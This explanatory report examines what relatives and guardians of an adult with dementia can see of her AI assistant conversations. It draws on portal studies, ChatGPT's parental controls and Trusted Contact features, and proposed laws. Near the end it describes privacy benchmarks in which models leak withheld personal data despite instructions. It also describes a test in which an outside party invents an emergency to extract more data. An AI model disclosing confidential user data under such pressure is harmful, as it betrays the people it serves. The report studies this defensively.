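The two arguments mostly concern different records, so a portal that could separate those records reliably would settle much of the dispute. Until hospitals have one, releasing records by default and withholding them by default will each harm someone. A hospital can release a withheld record later but can't take back a released one, and the same is true of Ruth's chats. This is a good reason to withhold a record when the software can't determine whether it belongs to a protected category, but not to withhold a heart scan.

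### What carries over to Ruth

Shared passwords are a problem for adults as well as adolescents. Ip and colleagues cite a study of adults with diabetes that estimated nearly half of patients' portal accounts contained messages written by proxies.

The link between consent and access also carries over to adults, at least in principle. If a court let Ruth keep the right to make her own decisions about counseling, HIPAA's relevance limit would give her guardian only a weak claim to read her counselor's notes. A limited guardianship order can therefore protect one adult's privacy in the way a minor-consent law protects the privacy of every teenager in a state.

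But a court order lists powers and may never mention counseling. HIPAA's rule on representatives doesn't list subjects that every adult under guardianship may keep private, though such a list might help Ruth. Fairview's policy hides information about physical or sexual abuse from all parents of adolescents unless the child agrees to share it, so staff don't have to suspect a particular parent first. An assistant could likewise hide Ruth's complaints about her relatives from every proxy unless she agrees to share them. Her son would then have no reason to take the restriction as an accusation. This is a proposal by analogy, and no law requires it.

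### Where the comparison fails

Adolescents generally become more capable on a fairly predictable schedule. An age limit of 12 or 13 is crude, but a child who is not ready for privacy at 12 will probably be ready later. Many people with dementia lose capacity, and at very different rates. Applying the adolescent system in reverse, with privacy shrinking as capacity declines, would give Ruth's niece more access every year. That may make sense for medication, since Ruth will need more help with it. It makes much less sense for what Ruth says about her family, because forgetting things does not make her safer from her relatives.

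The administrators whom Sisk and colleagues interviewed also defended adolescents' access as preparation for adulthood. That reason doesn't apply to Ruth, so her privacy has to be justified by others, such as her dignity, her safety and her willingness to confide in the assistant. Mistakes may also last longer for her. A teenager whose parents see too much can usually expect to control her own records at 18, but Ruth may live under a bad arrangement for the rest of her life.

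Ruth also had full privacy for decades before anyone acted for her. Her guardian is asking for access nobody had before, so it seems reasonable to expect him to justify each addition, whereas a 12-year-old is asking for an exception to access her parents have always had. Ruth's past is also useful in practice because it shows what she used to tell her son and what she kept to herself, habits that a 12-year-old has hardly had time to establish.

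A parent's authority also has a different source from that of a guardian or health care agent. The Johnsons rely on Supreme Court decisions that treat parents' control over their children's upbringing as a fundamental liberty. Ruth's son could not make that argument, because his authority comes from a document she signed or from a court, which can narrow or end it. The Johnsons' HIPAA argument could matter for adults too. If the court decided that hospitals must give personal representatives portal access on request, guardians and health care agents would probably cite the decision, although the rules for adults and minors are not identical.

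A guardian could object that the comparison with adolescents favors him, because a court has found that the adult in his care cannot make certain decisions, while nobody has made such a finding about a healthy 15-year-old. This is a good argument for letting the guardian see what he needs for those decisions. It doesn't apply to the decisions the court left with the adult, or to an agent under a power of attorney, who may have authority without any finding of incapacity.

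The comparison fits some adults with intellectual disabilities better than it fits Ruth. Many of them gain skills over time, and their parents often become their guardians when they turn 18. They may never have had much privacy. North Carolina's minor-consent law, for example, applies only to minors with the capacity to make the decision, so a teenager with a significant disability may have had no confidential care. A private conversation with an assistant could be new to such a person, so no one could learn much from their earlier habits about whether they wanted it.

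Fairview's private meeting might be the most useful practice to borrow, although it is what the Johnsons objected to most. Before a relative is linked to Ruth's assistant, someone outside the family could ask her privately what she wants that relative to see. An adult has a better claim to be asked than a child does, and Ruth may be able to answer even if she cannot manage her finances. But if her son requests full access and receives only partial access after the meeting, he will know that she said no.

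## What do adults want a caregiver to see, and do health portals let them choose?

Researchers have asked some older and disabled adults what their family may see, the same question Fairview's staff wanted to ask the Johnsons' daughter. Most of these adults want a caregiver's help but also want to keep some things private, and what they keep private depends a good deal on who the caregiver is. Hospitals have offered proxy accounts to adults for years, so patient portals show how well software handles these preferences. Research on AI assistants is newer and relies more on hypothetical situations.

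### One caregiver may see what another may not

*Information Sharing Preferences of Older Patients and Their Families* (Crotty et al., 2015) reports on focus groups in which participants over 75 raised concerns about autonomy and control. It concludes that it would be difficult to design one form of proxy access to suit every patient and caregiver. *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use* (Latulipe, Quandt et al., 2018) cites that conclusion, and its own interviews help to explain it.

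Researchers spoke to 10 patients aged 60 to 71 with chronic illnesses, recruited through a clinic that mostly treats people with Medicaid or no insurance. All 10 had at least one caregiver, and most saw advantages in a caregiver using the portal. One woman could not understand the abbreviations in her test results until her health assistant and daughter-in-law read them with her. One man's sister kept track of his appointments from another state during his cancer treatment.

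The patients' limits were much less uniform:

| Patient | Caregiver | Would share | Would rather keep private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with HIV | Friend | His record, in an emergency | His HIV status at other times |
| Man with two caregivers | Brother and home health aide | Bills, with his brother | Bills, from the aide |
| Man treated for cancer | Sister and neighbor | Appointments, with his sister | Bills, from both; his drinking, from the neighbor |
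| Woman whose husband does not use the internet | Best friend, as a possible helper | Health information, appointments, prescriptions | Bills |
| Woman helped by her niece | Niece | Medical bills | Her bank balance |

No simple rule fits all five. A portal that showed caregivers health information but not bills would suit the woman with the best friend but needlessly restrict the niece. The man who worried about his drinking had nothing to hide from his doctor, who had presumably asked about alcohol at a routine checkup, but he didn't want his neighbor, who didn't drink, to know that he did.

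Some of these answers were guesses, because the interviewers asked patients to imagine a diagnosis such as HIV. The man who did have HIV had not told his friend. He would accept her finding out through the portal if she needed access to help him in an emergency, though he sounded reluctant even about that. Latulipe and colleagues suggest a "break-glass" control for such cases, a form of emergency override. The system would grant a proxy temporary access beyond their usual scope for a stated danger and record it. The patient would choose in advance who could use the control and would get an alert afterward.

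Most of the patients did not know that their portal showed bills. Four of the 10 had given a caregiver their password, which gave access to everything in the portal. None had set up an official proxy account, although the hospital offered one to anyone who completed a paper form. People often reuse passwords, so a patient who shares one to let a daughter check appointments may also be giving her access to a bank account or email.

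Ten interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, but they do show that a patient can willingly share a password without agreeing to share everything it gives access to. If Ruth gave her son her login so that he could pay the gas bill, he could not reasonably treat it as permission to read what she tells the assistant about him.

### Choosing who, but rarely what

A survey of 102 US hospitals, published in 2020 by several of the same researchers, measured how much choice portals gave adult patients. It found that 68% of the hospitals offered proxy accounts for adults' caregivers. Of the hospitals with such accounts, only 19% let patients limit what the proxy saw:

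0.68 × 0.19 ≈ 0.13

At about 13% of the hospitals, a patient could name a proxy and still withhold some information from the proxy. In the same study, 45% of the hospital staff surveyed endorsed sharing a login. Staff who give this advice are probably trying to help, but they are telling patients to give up the separate login that would show who had read the record.

Three years later, 18 people tested the process themselves in a "secret shopper" exercise described in *Shared Access to Adults' Patient Portals*. Between April and June 2023, they made 24 attempts to give a trusted person access to a portal or to get access to someone else's. The attempts involved 17 health care organizations and four commercial portal products. Fifteen attempts succeeded. Eight of those took less than an hour, one took a full day and six took longer.

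Some people could do everything online, while others had to print a form, get two signatures and mail it or deliver it by hand. One woman's husband was not a patient at her hospital, so he needed a new account, and the hospital checked his identity against his credit data. Staff told another participant that an adult could not give anyone else access and that she should use his login instead.

The shoppers belonged to a group that works to expand shared access, so they knew more about it than most patients. The general public would probably fail more often. The participants reported no bad experiences with sharing, but people who volunteer to test a portal with a trusted friend or relative are unlikely to be afraid of that person.

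The exercise doesn't show whether portals have improved since the hospital survey, because 15 successful attempts out of 24 can't be compared with 68% of hospitals. The clearest sign of progress is that participants completed nine of the 24 attempts entirely online. Patients' control over what caregivers see seems to have changed much less. According to *Shared Access to Adults' Patient Portals*, a caregiver with a proxy account can usually see everything in the patient's portal. The article's closing quiz on the benefits of shared access includes, as a wrong answer, that the patient can decide what the other person sees.

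Developers are working on software that would label parts of a record as sensitive so that a patient could withhold them, but the article warns that vendors find this difficult and won't finish soon. Some hospitals already filter what parents see in a teenager's record, so filtering an adult's record is evidently possible, though the filtering is often crude.

Easier sign-up also has a drawback for someone in Ruth's position. A paper form that needs her signature is a nuisance for an honest niece, but it may stop a son who wants access without asking. If Ruth could approve a proxy with a few taps in her account, anyone who knew her password could approve one too.

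### How comfortable people are with an assistant passing things on

AI assistants raise a question that portals mostly did not, which is how adults feel about the system itself using their personal information as well as showing it to others. Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked about both in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*. They built ARC, a voice assistant that leads older people through structured conversations about mood, memory, exercise and social life. Eighty adults aged 65 to 80 talked to it over three days and rated a set of cards, each describing one kind of personal data and who would use or receive it.

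Participants rated their comfort from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 7 (very comfortable). The average was 5.50 for ARC itself using the data to personalize its help, 5.28 for ARC sharing the data with clinicians, and 5.05 for ARC sharing it with care partners, such as a relative or home aide. All three averages are above the midpoint of 4, so participants were, on average, fairly comfortable with every recipient.

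The kind of data accounted for about four times as much of the variation in comfort ratings as the recipient did, though both effects were small. Participants were most comfortable sharing demographic information (5.89), much less comfortable sharing voice recordings (4.90), and least comfortable sharing what they had told ARC about their past (4.59). A proxy could usually do without these stories about the past, which are seldom needed to pay a bill or choose a treatment.

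The gap between the ratings for the AI and for care partners does not prove that older people trust AI more than they trust other people, as Viranda and colleagues themselves warn. Participants rated sharing with people on the second day and use by ARC on the third, when they had spent more time with the assistant and may have grown used to it. The cards also grouped relatives with home aides, although the man with two caregivers in the portal interviews trusted his brother, but not his aide, with bills.

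The sharing was also hypothetical. Before they started, participants learned that only the research team could see their data, so no family member would hear the recordings. They reported largely preserved thinking and memory, and 89% had used a conversational AI system before. Viranda and colleagues plan to study people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline beyond normal aging that falls short of dementia, but they did not recruit for it in this study, so Ruth's answers might well differ from the participants'.

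They recommend separate permissions, which the user can change later, for what the assistant may use and what it may share. For example, a person could let it use sleep data for advice but keep that data out of summaries for relatives. This separation fails on a login that Ruth shares with her son, because permission to use her data also lets the assistant use it in its answers to him.

### Hiding care from one's own children

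People's current behavior is better evidence than their ratings on a card. For *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2025), Lee, Deshields and colleagues interviewed 10 older adults who reported that their memory or thinking had declined beyond ordinary aging. Each took part with a friend or relative who helped them, and the researchers spoke to every pair three times over about three weeks. All the older adults had lower incomes, lived in poorer neighborhoods, or met a similar criterion.

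They told each helper only what the task required. A neighbor who drove someone to an appointment would typically know the time and address, but not the reason for the visit or who else was helping. Many freely told neighbors about needs they hid from their adult children.

One 86-year-old woman used a power wheelchair and a catheter. Her neighbors came in every morning to help her get dressed, and she left her front door unlocked for them. She worked to keep this from her son, who had a job and three college-age children and sometimes got angry that she did not call him for help. She wanted to manage without him for as long as she could, and she gave no sign of fearing him.

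This is a problem for a system that assigns access by legal role. Suppose the woman had named her son as her health proxy years earlier. He would then have the strongest legal claim to know that she could no longer dress herself, but he would also be the person she most wanted to hide it from. A privacy rule that applied only to suspected abuse would not help her either, because nobody was abusing her.

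Her secrecy also carried risks beyond the unlocked door. Lee and colleagues saw rooms so cluttered that moving around in them was dangerous. Participants skipped meals, put off bathing and canceled medical appointments when a ride fell through. The helpers did not mention these problems, perhaps out of tact or because they saw the person too often to notice gradual change. A son who knew about these problems might have prevented a fall.

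As a compromise, Lee and colleagues suggest that an assistant could detect such problems early and reveal them in stages. It would first send a nearby friend just enough detail to act on, then later send distant relatives a brief summary. This follows the participants' own habits fairly closely. The researchers deliberately did not ask them about AI, so they never judged the idea, but the woman with the catheter would probably have objected to the summary.

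The study provides little evidence from people who had information withheld from them. Only one of the 10 helpers was an adult child, and half were friends or neighbors, who already knew the secrets.

### Who controls the assistant

Caregivers see the matter differently. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) showed storyboards to 34 people and asked what an assistant should do in each scene. The participants were 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy, nine with memory problems, and a family caregiver for each of those nine. In one storyboard, the assistant tells an older woman that she has been giving her niece unusually large sums of money. In another, it tells a daughter that her parent has not bathed for days.

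The caregivers wanted to control the assistant because they felt ultimately responsible for the person. They also wanted to decide who it shared information with, often to protect the person's dignity. One man recalled how deeply losing control of his finances had hurt his father, and he would not have wanted an assistant to tell anyone but him. Protecting someone's dignity is a kind motive, but an abusive caregiver would ask for the same setting.

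Some caregivers did not want more information. Several worried they would miss something important in a stream of alerts. One wife said reports about her husband's driving would only cause her stress, though she did not want him to hurt anyone. A short list of events that need her attention would probably serve her better than full access to his conversations.

The people with memory problems were divided, sometimes within a single interview. One woman worried that her children could ask the assistant how she had been driving, and that it would "rat you out". A 69-year-old man, by contrast, said that if he were often making money mistakes like those in the story, his children would need to know. His permission depended on the mistakes being frequent and did not cover every conversation he might have in the meantime.

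Some of them also hoped the assistant would speak for them when they no longer could. One 70-year-old woman wanted her legal papers to give it a formal role so that, as with a will, she could make the decisions while her mind was still clear. A healthy participant described a friend whose son and lawyer had changed her will without consulting her. The friend was afraid her son would stop loving her if she found another lawyer. The participant thought an assistant could raise the matter more safely, because the children could not accuse it of wanting the money.

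These wishes conflict directly with the caregivers'. If the son controls the assistant, his mother cannot rely on it to argue against him. Chang and colleagues propose that as a person declines, the assistant should become an advocate for the older adult and an adviser to the caregiver. They do not work out what it should do when the older adult and the caregiver disagree about who may read a conversation.

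Having caregivers present probably hid some of this conflict. Participants with memory problems attended the sessions with their caregivers, so anyone who feared a husband or sister had to answer in front of them. Lee and colleagues also interviewed people in pairs. The woman with the catheter could talk about deceiving her son because her partner in the study was a neighbor, but she would have found it much harder to say that she distrusted the neighbor. Neither study can show how many people would want to hide something from the caregiver in the room.

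### Memory that turns up in the wrong place

Younger disabled adults already use assistants that remember what they say, and they can describe what goes wrong. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026), 12 disabled Americans described what they tell systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about their disabilities. Some were blind, some were deaf and some had limited mobility, and most had more than one disability.

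Many participants told the assistant what they needed rather than what condition they had. A blind participant would ask it to leave out stray punctuation that a screen reader would read aloud, without discussing blindness any further. Ruth could similarly ask for short answers without saying she has dementia. But the assistant might work out the diagnosis anyway. Two participants believed it had inferred their disability from other things they had typed or uploaded.

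Seven of the 12 liked the assistant remembering such details because it saved them from repeating themselves. This is a substantial benefit for someone who types slowly or forgets what they have already explained. If designers protected Ruth's privacy by switching off memory altogether, she might lose more than most users would.

Participants had problems when an assistant brought up a remembered fact in an unrelated conversation. One participant, who had set up a diet plan with an assistant, asked it where to go for dinner with a friend and was told that the restaurant did not suit the diet. Another, who did research for clients, found that the assistant had begun to treat a client's details as the participant's own. In Ruth's kitchen, mistakes like these could involve other people. If her niece asked about her own low mood, the question could end up in Ruth's saved memories, where a relative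 might take it as a symptom of Ruth's.

People also may not know what they have disclosed. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users, in which the system had created 96% of the entries without a user request. About a third of the users had health information among their saved memories. One of the 12 interviewees learned only during the interview that assistants keep memories.

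The interviewers suggested several controls, including a switch on each message that tells the assistant whether to remember it. Four of the eight people who discussed the switch did not want it. One said they could not predict when a fact would become relevant. Another said they would never use the switch because they would not notice what the assistant was saving. Deciding message by message would be even harder for a person with dementia.

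Participants showed more interest in other kinds of control:

- *Scope:* which conversations a remembered fact may enter, such as keeping work apart from health.
- *Retention:* how long the assistant keeps it. One participant suggested a limit of a year.
- *Provenance:* whether the assistant explains which earlier remark it is relying on, and why.
- *Access:* who can open the account.

Only one or two people argued for some of these, and Taheri and colleagues present them as ideas to test. Of these, access matters most for Ruth. A blind participant with several other disabilities, who sometimes used a sibling's paid account, was happy for the assistant to remember everything on one condition: "The only thing I want control over is who can access my ChatGPT account." The same person sometimes turned off the phone's screen and speech and read on a braille display so that nobody nearby could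 follow.

Showing provenance on a shared assistant could reveal private information. An explanation such as "because you said your son worries you about money" would be useful to Ruth when she is alone. If the kitchen speaker said it while her son was in the room, he would hear what she had confided. The assistant would have to identify who was listening before it gave an explanation.

### From stated comfort to real choices

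A person's stated comfort with sharing may not predict what they would choose. The portal patients objected to caregivers seeing their bills, but some had already shared a password that revealed them, without knowing that it did. A designer who looked only at how many older people share passwords would wrongly conclude that they don't mind what caregivers see.

Small changes to a question can also change the answers a lot. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60% of respondents said they would prefer an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if the tool did not save or share the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if a technology company received the images. The average of 5.05 for care partners might change as much if the card named a particular son and a particular complaint about him.

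More control might even lead people to share more. One of the disabled interviewees, who told assistants as little as possible, said they might disclose more if they could see and limit what the company kept. That is also a prediction about their own behavior, but it suggests that Ruth's niece could learn more if Ruth trusted the assistant to keep some things from her niece.

A better test would give families a working assistant for several months, let the main user set each relative's access in private, and record what the user chose and later changed. Researchers would also need to ask the user about regrets without the relatives present. None of the studies of assistants described here did this. Until one does, an average rating is weak support for any default setting and should count for less than a direct answer from the person concerned.

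### Adults under guardianship

The people with the most at stake are largely missing from these studies. Latulipe and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Chang and colleagues all recruited people who were well enough to give informed consent. That is a sensible ethical safeguard, but it would probably have excluded Ruth, whose dementia is moderate, and anyone more impaired than she is. None of Lee's participants had a diagnosis of dementia. The three studies do include many people on low incomes, who are often absent from research on new technology.

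None of the studies of assistants reports recruiting people under guardianship. In the interviews, the closest example of a proxy with legal powers was one portal patient's brother, who held a power of attorney. This matters because nearly all the participants could still overrule their caregivers. The woman with the catheter could keep her secret because her son had no authority to demand the truth or change her passwords, whereas a guardian might have the authority to do both.

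Adults with intellectual disabilities are just as rare in this research. One of the 12 disabled interviewees reported a cognitive disability, alongside blindness and several others. The group was unusually experienced with technology, and several worked in software or assistive technology. Their complaints about hard-to-find settings probably apply even more to someone who reads with difficulty, but their preferences may not apply. A person whose parents have always read their messages might rate full access as comfortable because they have never known anything else.

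Researchers can ask such adults by using plain language and pictures, and the storyboard method seems well suited to this. Speaking to them alone is harder. A researcher may first need the guardian's permission to interview someone under full guardianship, and a guardian who reads everything has an obvious reason to refuse.

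## What do today's AI assistants reveal to a parent, caregiver or other user?

Companies have already decided what a second person may see, without waiting for research on adults under guardianship. OpenAI has two ChatGPT features that involve a second person. Parental controls link a parent's account to a teenager's, and Trusted Contact lets an adult name one person whom OpenAI may alert in a crisis. Neither feature would limit what Ruth's son could read if he signed in as her.

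### What a linked parent sees

A parent and a teenager can link their ChatGPT accounts if either sends an invitation and the other accepts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a linked parent cannot read the teenager's conversations or chat history, or follow their activity in real time. OpenAI's support staff cannot give the parent a transcript either.

The parent can turn off ChatGPT's voice mode, saved memories or connection to health records, and can set quiet hours when the teenager cannot use it. The teenager can see these settings but not change them. Turning off the health connection deletes the synced data, so a parent can delete data they are not allowed to read.

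Similar powers over an adult would need more caution. If Ruth's son could set quiet hours, he could stop her from using the assistant in the evening, when she sometimes talks about him, without seeing anything she said.

OpenAI may alert a linked parent in these situations:

- Trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern.
- Trained reviewers identify behavior that may be associated with disordered eating.
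- OpenAI permanently closes the teenager's account over conversations relating to acts of violence.
- ChatGPT ends a conversation, or temporarily suspends the account, over a serious concern about violence or harm to others. OpenAI is still introducing these alerts.

The alert briefly describes the type of concern and any action taken on the account. It may include advice on finding help, but it does not include the conversation.

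The list of alerts that parents can receive has grown since the feature began. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) described alerts about self-harm, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) added eating disorders. The setting that lets the company use a linked teenager's conversations to improve its models is also now on by default, though an earlier help page, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, listed it as off by default. An adult who agreed to let a relative receive one kind of alert could find a year later that the relative was receiving several. A shared assistant should probably ask for consent again before it shares more with a proxy.

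Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their ChatGPT accounts at any time, but OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does it. The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the teenager as 18 or older. Parents of people with intellectual disabilities often become their guardians at 18, so a parent could gain legal authority just as they lose the parental controls. OpenAI says a parent may be able to send another invitation, but the account holder would have to accept it. The help page gives no procedure for a guardian with a court order.

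### One person of the user's choice

Trusted Contact is closer to what Ruth might use, because it is for adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the announcement from May 7, suggests a friend, family member or caregiver as the contact. The process, which OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes in more detail, works as follows:

1. The user enters one adult's name and email address, and that person has a week to accept.
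2. Automated systems look for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. If they flag a conversation for review, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact.
4. Trained reviewers assess the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, OpenAI tells the contact that the user discussed suicide and asks them to check in.

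The contact receives no transcript or details of the chat. But OpenAI's reviewers may read the conversation, which some people would mind less than a relative reading it.

The advance warning is the most useful part of this design for a protected person because it keeps an alert from coming as a surprise. It would work less well for Ruth, who might have forgotten it by the time her niece called. OpenAI also doesn't describe any way for the user to cancel an alert during the review.

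A user who has become afraid of their trusted contact cannot remove them quietly, because the contact receives a notice, according to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*. Even correcting a phone number requires removing the person and inviting them again. When a contact removes themselves, OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* says the user is told only that the person is unable to take the role at this time, which does not reveal that the contact chose to leave.

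The feature can also be hard to find. NPR (2026) reported that its reporter, her editor and several other ChatGPT users had never seen a prompt about it. A colleague who opened a new account didn't see one either. When she asked ChatGPT aloud about Trusted Contact, it suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. It also said the feature did not yet work in voice conversations, the kind Ruth mostly has.

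Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that the feature should ideally be offered before an emergency. This matters even more with dementia, because Ruth may later be unable to choose a contact. If nobody helps her choose while she can, her son could use her login to name himself as the contact. The form has a consent checkbox, but anyone signed in as Ruth could tick it.

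### When the parent or contact is the danger

Neither feature has a published exception for a parent or contact who is harming the user. The parental controls help page did not mention this possibility in its August 2026 or November version. Tech Edition (2025) noted the same gap in OpenAI's launch announcement.

Alerts cover only a limited list of subjects, which offers some protection. A girl who tells ChatGPT only that her father hits her has raised none of them, so OpenAI should have no reason to alert him. But if she also says that his violence has made her suicidal, OpenAI might alert him, because each teenager can link to only one parent and he may be that parent. The message would leave out what she said about him, but he might guess it or force her to tell him.

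OpenAI's reviewers may withhold an alert when a teenager describes an abusive parent. The company has said that it shares only what is needed to protect the teenager, and a reviewer could reasonably decide to tell the parent nothing. But OpenAI has not announced such an exception, so a teenager cannot rely on it. In 2025 the company was also working out when to contact emergency services. Its example was an imminent threat to life when it could not reach a parent, which does not cover a dangerous parent who responds immediately.

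There is a good argument for alerting parents by default. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft said that one of the most effective treatments for adolescent eating disorders depends on the family. She also acknowledged that some parents may contribute to the problem. This seems to support alerting parents by default with an exception for such parents, which is roughly how HIPAA treats a patient's representative.

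Trusted Contact deals with the problem by letting the adult choose the contact. If Ruth is afraid of her son, she can name her niece or a friend. This is an advantage over a system that alerts whoever has legal authority. But Ruth can name only one person, and her son could pressure her into naming him, much as an abuser can pressure someone into signing a power of attorney.

### Do the alerts arrive?

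An alert is a good substitute for reading someone's conversations only if it arrives when it should. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers created more than a dozen new accounts for fictional teenagers, linked each one to a parent account, and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

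One of the invented teenagers, a 14-year-old called Amara, lived with an abusive father. A test message, apparently hers, warned that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. None of the teenagers' parents received an alert, so the lack of one in Amara's case does not show that OpenAI would protect a girl like her.

Alerts did arrive in a longer set of tests. Before OpenAI launched its teen version in August, testers sent 990 messages from one linked account over several weeks, and psychiatrists judged that 541 of them warranted crisis resources. The parent account received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, 450 messages from a second account triggered two more alerts, each within an hour of testing on the relevant subject. Neither of these gave the time of the conversation. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend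 more on an account's history than on how alarming any one conversation is.

OpenAI disputes this. In a statement to Marketplace (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026), it said that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. It had told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can start. The testers found that some of their accounts had been linked for longer than that, but did not publish how many.

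The accounts that produced alerts fit either explanation, because they had both weeks of sensitive conversations and weeks for the link to become active. The best evidence against OpenAI's explanation is the new accounts that produced no alerts even after being linked for more than three hours, but its strength depends on how many there were, which has not been published. People Matters' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* adds that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates.

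Faster alerts are possible. Common Sense Media reports that in its tests of mental health apps for teenagers, explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. Those apps serve fewer people than ChatGPT and are designed for such conversations, so the comparison is not quite fair.

A guardian who accepts alerts instead of full access to transcripts relies on those alerts to work. If Ruth's niece hears nothing for a month, she may conclude that Ruth is well when the system has missed something. The product should include a clear warning that a lack of alerts is weak evidence that Ruth is well.

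### Other products

Other companies have different rules about what users can see. The holder of an ordinary Amazon Alexa account can review its saved requests, including those made by other people in the house. If Ruth's son registered the kitchen speaker in his own name, he could probably see what she asked it.

Amazon once sold a more private service for families of older people, called Alexa Together. A relative could see broad categories of activity, such as entertainment, but not the particular requests. Amazon closed the service in 2024. ElliQ, a tabletop companion robot for older adults made by Intuition Robotics, has an app that gives relatives updates on the person's wellbeing if the older adult agrees.

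Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, introduced weekly reports for parents in 2025. The reports show how much time a teenager spends on the service and which characters the teenager talks to most, but not the conversations. The company later stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats.

| Product | Second user | What the second user gets |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT parental controls | One linked parent or guardian of a teenager | Control of settings, and brief safety alerts |
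| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | One adult the user chooses | A brief alert about suicide |
| Ordinary Alexa account | Whoever holds the account | Saved request history |
| Alexa Together (closed) | A relative | Categories of activity, without the requests |
| ElliQ | A relative, with consent | Updates on wellbeing |
| Character.AI reports | A teenager's parent | Time spent and characters used |

Even a list of characters can reveal what the teenager wanted to talk about, since a character's name may describe the topic exactly.

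None of these products appears to have a role for an adult's legal guardian, with access that follows the limits in a court order. A guardian has to either link to the account as a relative, which requires the adult's agreement, or use the adult's password. Linking may give a guardian with real duties too little information, while using the password gives almost any guardian too much.

### Laws on notifying parents

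California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for when a user talks about suicide, including referring the user to a crisis service. The referral goes to the user, so the law doesn't need an exception for violent parents.

The CHAT Act, a bill Senator Jon Husted introduced in Congress in September 2025, would go further. It would require companies to link a minor's companion chatbot account to a parent's account, and to inform the parent immediately of any interaction involving suicidal thoughts, whatever the teenager says about the parent. Unless lawmakers add an exception for abuse at home, a company that suspected a father of causing his daughter's despair might still have to alert him.

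Supporters of mandatory notice can reply that most parents are not abusive and that a suicidal child may need help within hours. An exception could let a company alert another adult or an emergency service instead when the conversation gives reason to fear the parent, without weakening the rule for other families. But the company would have to decide quickly, and it might alert the parent anyway for fear of breaking the law.

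Both measures concern companies' duties in a crisis, and the duty to notify a parent applies only to minors. Neither measure would entitle Ruth's son to an alert about her.

### Can a language model keep a secret?

To test whether a language model withholds what it should, researchers give it private facts about an invented person and a task that needs only some of them. Following the idea of contextual integrity, they decide beforehand which facts are appropriate for the task and recipient, then count the inappropriate ones in the model's answer. A good test also counts the necessary facts the model leaves out, because otherwise a model that said nothing would get a perfect score.

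*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind for assistants with long-term memory. Each invented user had more than 100 personal attributes, and the model carried out tasks that involved different recipients. The worst model revealed up to 69% of the attributes it should have withheld. OpenAI's GPT-5 revealed only 0.1% on a single task, but 9.6% over 40 tasks. The rate reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times, with different runs revealing different facts.

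The increase is important for a family that uses an assistant every day. Suppose, as an illustration, that each question from Ruth's son has a 1% chance of drawing out something private, and that the questions are independent. After 200 questions, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A model that kept Ruth's secrets 99% of the time would therefore probably fail her within a few months.

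Telling a model to keep information private does not reliably stop it from sharing that information. In *MAGPIE* (2025), Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues gave AI agents private information and had them work with other agents on 200 tasks, such as negotiations. Even with explicit instructions not to share it, GPT-5 revealed up to 35.1% of the sensitive information and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%. The tasks were deliberately difficult, because the private information was relevant to a good result. In *CIMemories*, prompts that stressed privacy tended to make models share everything or nothing.

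OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better. The scenarios were also invented, and none involved a son asking a kitchen speaker about his mother. The percentages therefore don't reliably predict how often Ruth's assistant would leak private information, but they are a good reason not to rely on the model alone to withhold it.

### Filtering before the model answers

A safer design withholds the private data from the model. When Ruth's son asks a question, the system would identify him, look up which records he is allowed to see, and give the model only those. The model could then answer his question about the gas bill without being able to reveal records he isn't allowed to see.

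Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues (2024) tested a filter for user data in *AirGapAgent*. One model saw the user's data and the original task, and selected only the data the task needed. A second model, which talked to the outside party, received only that selection. The researchers then had the outside party invent a context, such as an emergency, to justify asking for more. An ordinary agent using Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the user's data without this attack and 45% with it. The agent with the filter protected 97% during the same attack.

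An instruction to the assistant has to withstand every question and excuse a persistent relative can think of. A filter restricts the data before the relative's arguments can affect access to it, and engineers can inspect what it allows and blocks without guessing how a conversation will go.

Filtering also avoids a problem with refusals. If the son asks whether his mother has mentioned him and the assistant replies that it cannot discuss that, he will suspect that she has. A model with no access to her conversations can give him the same answer whether or not she has mentioned him, provided the designers make that its standard answer.

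The filter can still make mistakes. It may misclassify Ruth's remark about skipping her tablets because of money, or send the son a saved summary that reveals more than the remark itself. It also can't tell who is asking when people share a login.

### Whose instructions the model follows

Some of the rules that developers publish for their models deal with conflicts between the people involved. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Ruth and her son are both users, so the ranking does not settle a disagreement between them.

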